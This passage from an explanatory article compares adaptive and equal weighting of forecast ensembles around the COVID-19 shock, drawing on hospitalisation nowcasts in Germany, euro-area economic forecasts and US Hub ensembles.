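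The design did not give fast reweighting much of a chance. For its forecasts, EXP3 used the average of its weights over the whole fitting window, not the latest ones. It also updated only one randomly chosen model at each step, although the results of all ten were known. With a ten-day window, a top reward in the first step would raise a model's weight from 10% to 49%, so chance had a large influence on any single run. (The researchers reduced it by repeating the procedure on 300 altered copies of the data.)

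Karami and colleagues weighted each model by how closely it matched the data it was fitted to, rather than by the accuracy of its past forecasts, and a flexible model can fit well but forecast badly. They also used finalised case counts, so they did not test how the adaptive weights perform when data are later revised. They conclude that adaptive weighting complements simple averages, which remained competitive in several settings.

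### Too little evidence from after the shock

In Germany, revisions made recent performance especially hard to judge. Health authorities assigned each COVID-19 hospitalisation to the case's registration date, and the count for a given date could keep rising for weeks. Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, combined eight nowcasts of this series from November 2021 to April 2022. They treated a figure as final after 40 days, so weights based only on final figures would ignore the latest 40 days of performance. To include those days, they substituted the current equally weighted nowcast for the missing final figures, but this favours models that agree with the average.

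Weighting improved the scores modestly in a few versions and made them worse in most. Simple schemes did better than complex ones, and the weighted ensembles' ranges contained the outcome more reliably. Correcting each model separately worked better:

corrected nowcast = count so far + φ × (nowcast − count so far)

If hospitals have reported 1,000 patients, the nowcast is 1,500 and φ is 1.2, the corrected nowcast is 1,600. Amaral and colleagues estimated a separate φ for each quantile from past errors. The correction improved almost every model without changing any model's weight in the ensemble.

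Economic forecasters had even less to learn from in 2020, because their outcomes arrive quarterly. *Flexible global forecast combinations* (Thompson, Qian and Vasnev, 2022) combines 34 professional forecasters' predictions of euro-area growth, inflation and unemployment, one and two years ahead. Its method lets the weights differ across these six tasks but pulls them towards a common set, so a forecaster's record on inflation can affect its weight for growth.

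In 2017–19, the most flexible version had a mean squared error 17% to 23% below that of equal weights on average, depending on how the researchers grouped the tasks. In 2020–21, the advantage shrank to 2% to 3%. A version without negative weights was 1% to 2% better than equal weights before the pandemic, and afterwards ranged from 3% better to slightly worse. Results varied widely between tasks, and even before 2020 the flexible version's error on its worst task was up to 56% higher than with equal weights.

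Thompson and colleagues stopped training at the end of 2019 so that the extreme pandemic figures would not distort the weights. Their results therefore show how pre-pandemic weights performed after the shock, but not how fast new weights could have recovered. The pandemic probably added a large error that all the forecasters shared, which no weights can remove and which shrinks any gain from weighting in percentage terms. The smaller advantage therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the old weights had become wrong. Thompson and colleagues considered equal weights the suitable choice until more data arrived, because there were so few observations after the break.

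### When to use equal weights after a shock

Whether to reweight depends on how long a good forecaster stays good compared with how long its scores take to arrive. If the best forecaster changes every few weeks and the weights are based on 12 weeks of scores, as with US cases, equal weights are better. They are also better in the first weeks after a shock, when almost no forecasts made since the shock have been scored, and in places where many forecasts are missing. If most of the error is shared by all forecasters, estimating weights adds noise for little possible gain.

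A long record of stable model rankings is a good reason to use weights, as the Hub did for deaths. Even then, a cap on the weights or a constant pull towards equal weights limits the damage if the top-ranked model fails. If the pool contains extreme forecasts, the equally weighted combination should be a median, because the Hub's equally weighted mean occasionally failed badly.

Equal weights avoid a second error at the peak, but they do not make an ensemble recover quickly. Ray and colleagues think the most promising approach for models with records over several waves is to base the weights on current conditions, such as whether cases are rising. An ensemble could then favour a model in phases where that model has done well before, without waiting for new scores. Similar methods for influenza learned from several years of data, which no forecaster has at the start of a pandemic.
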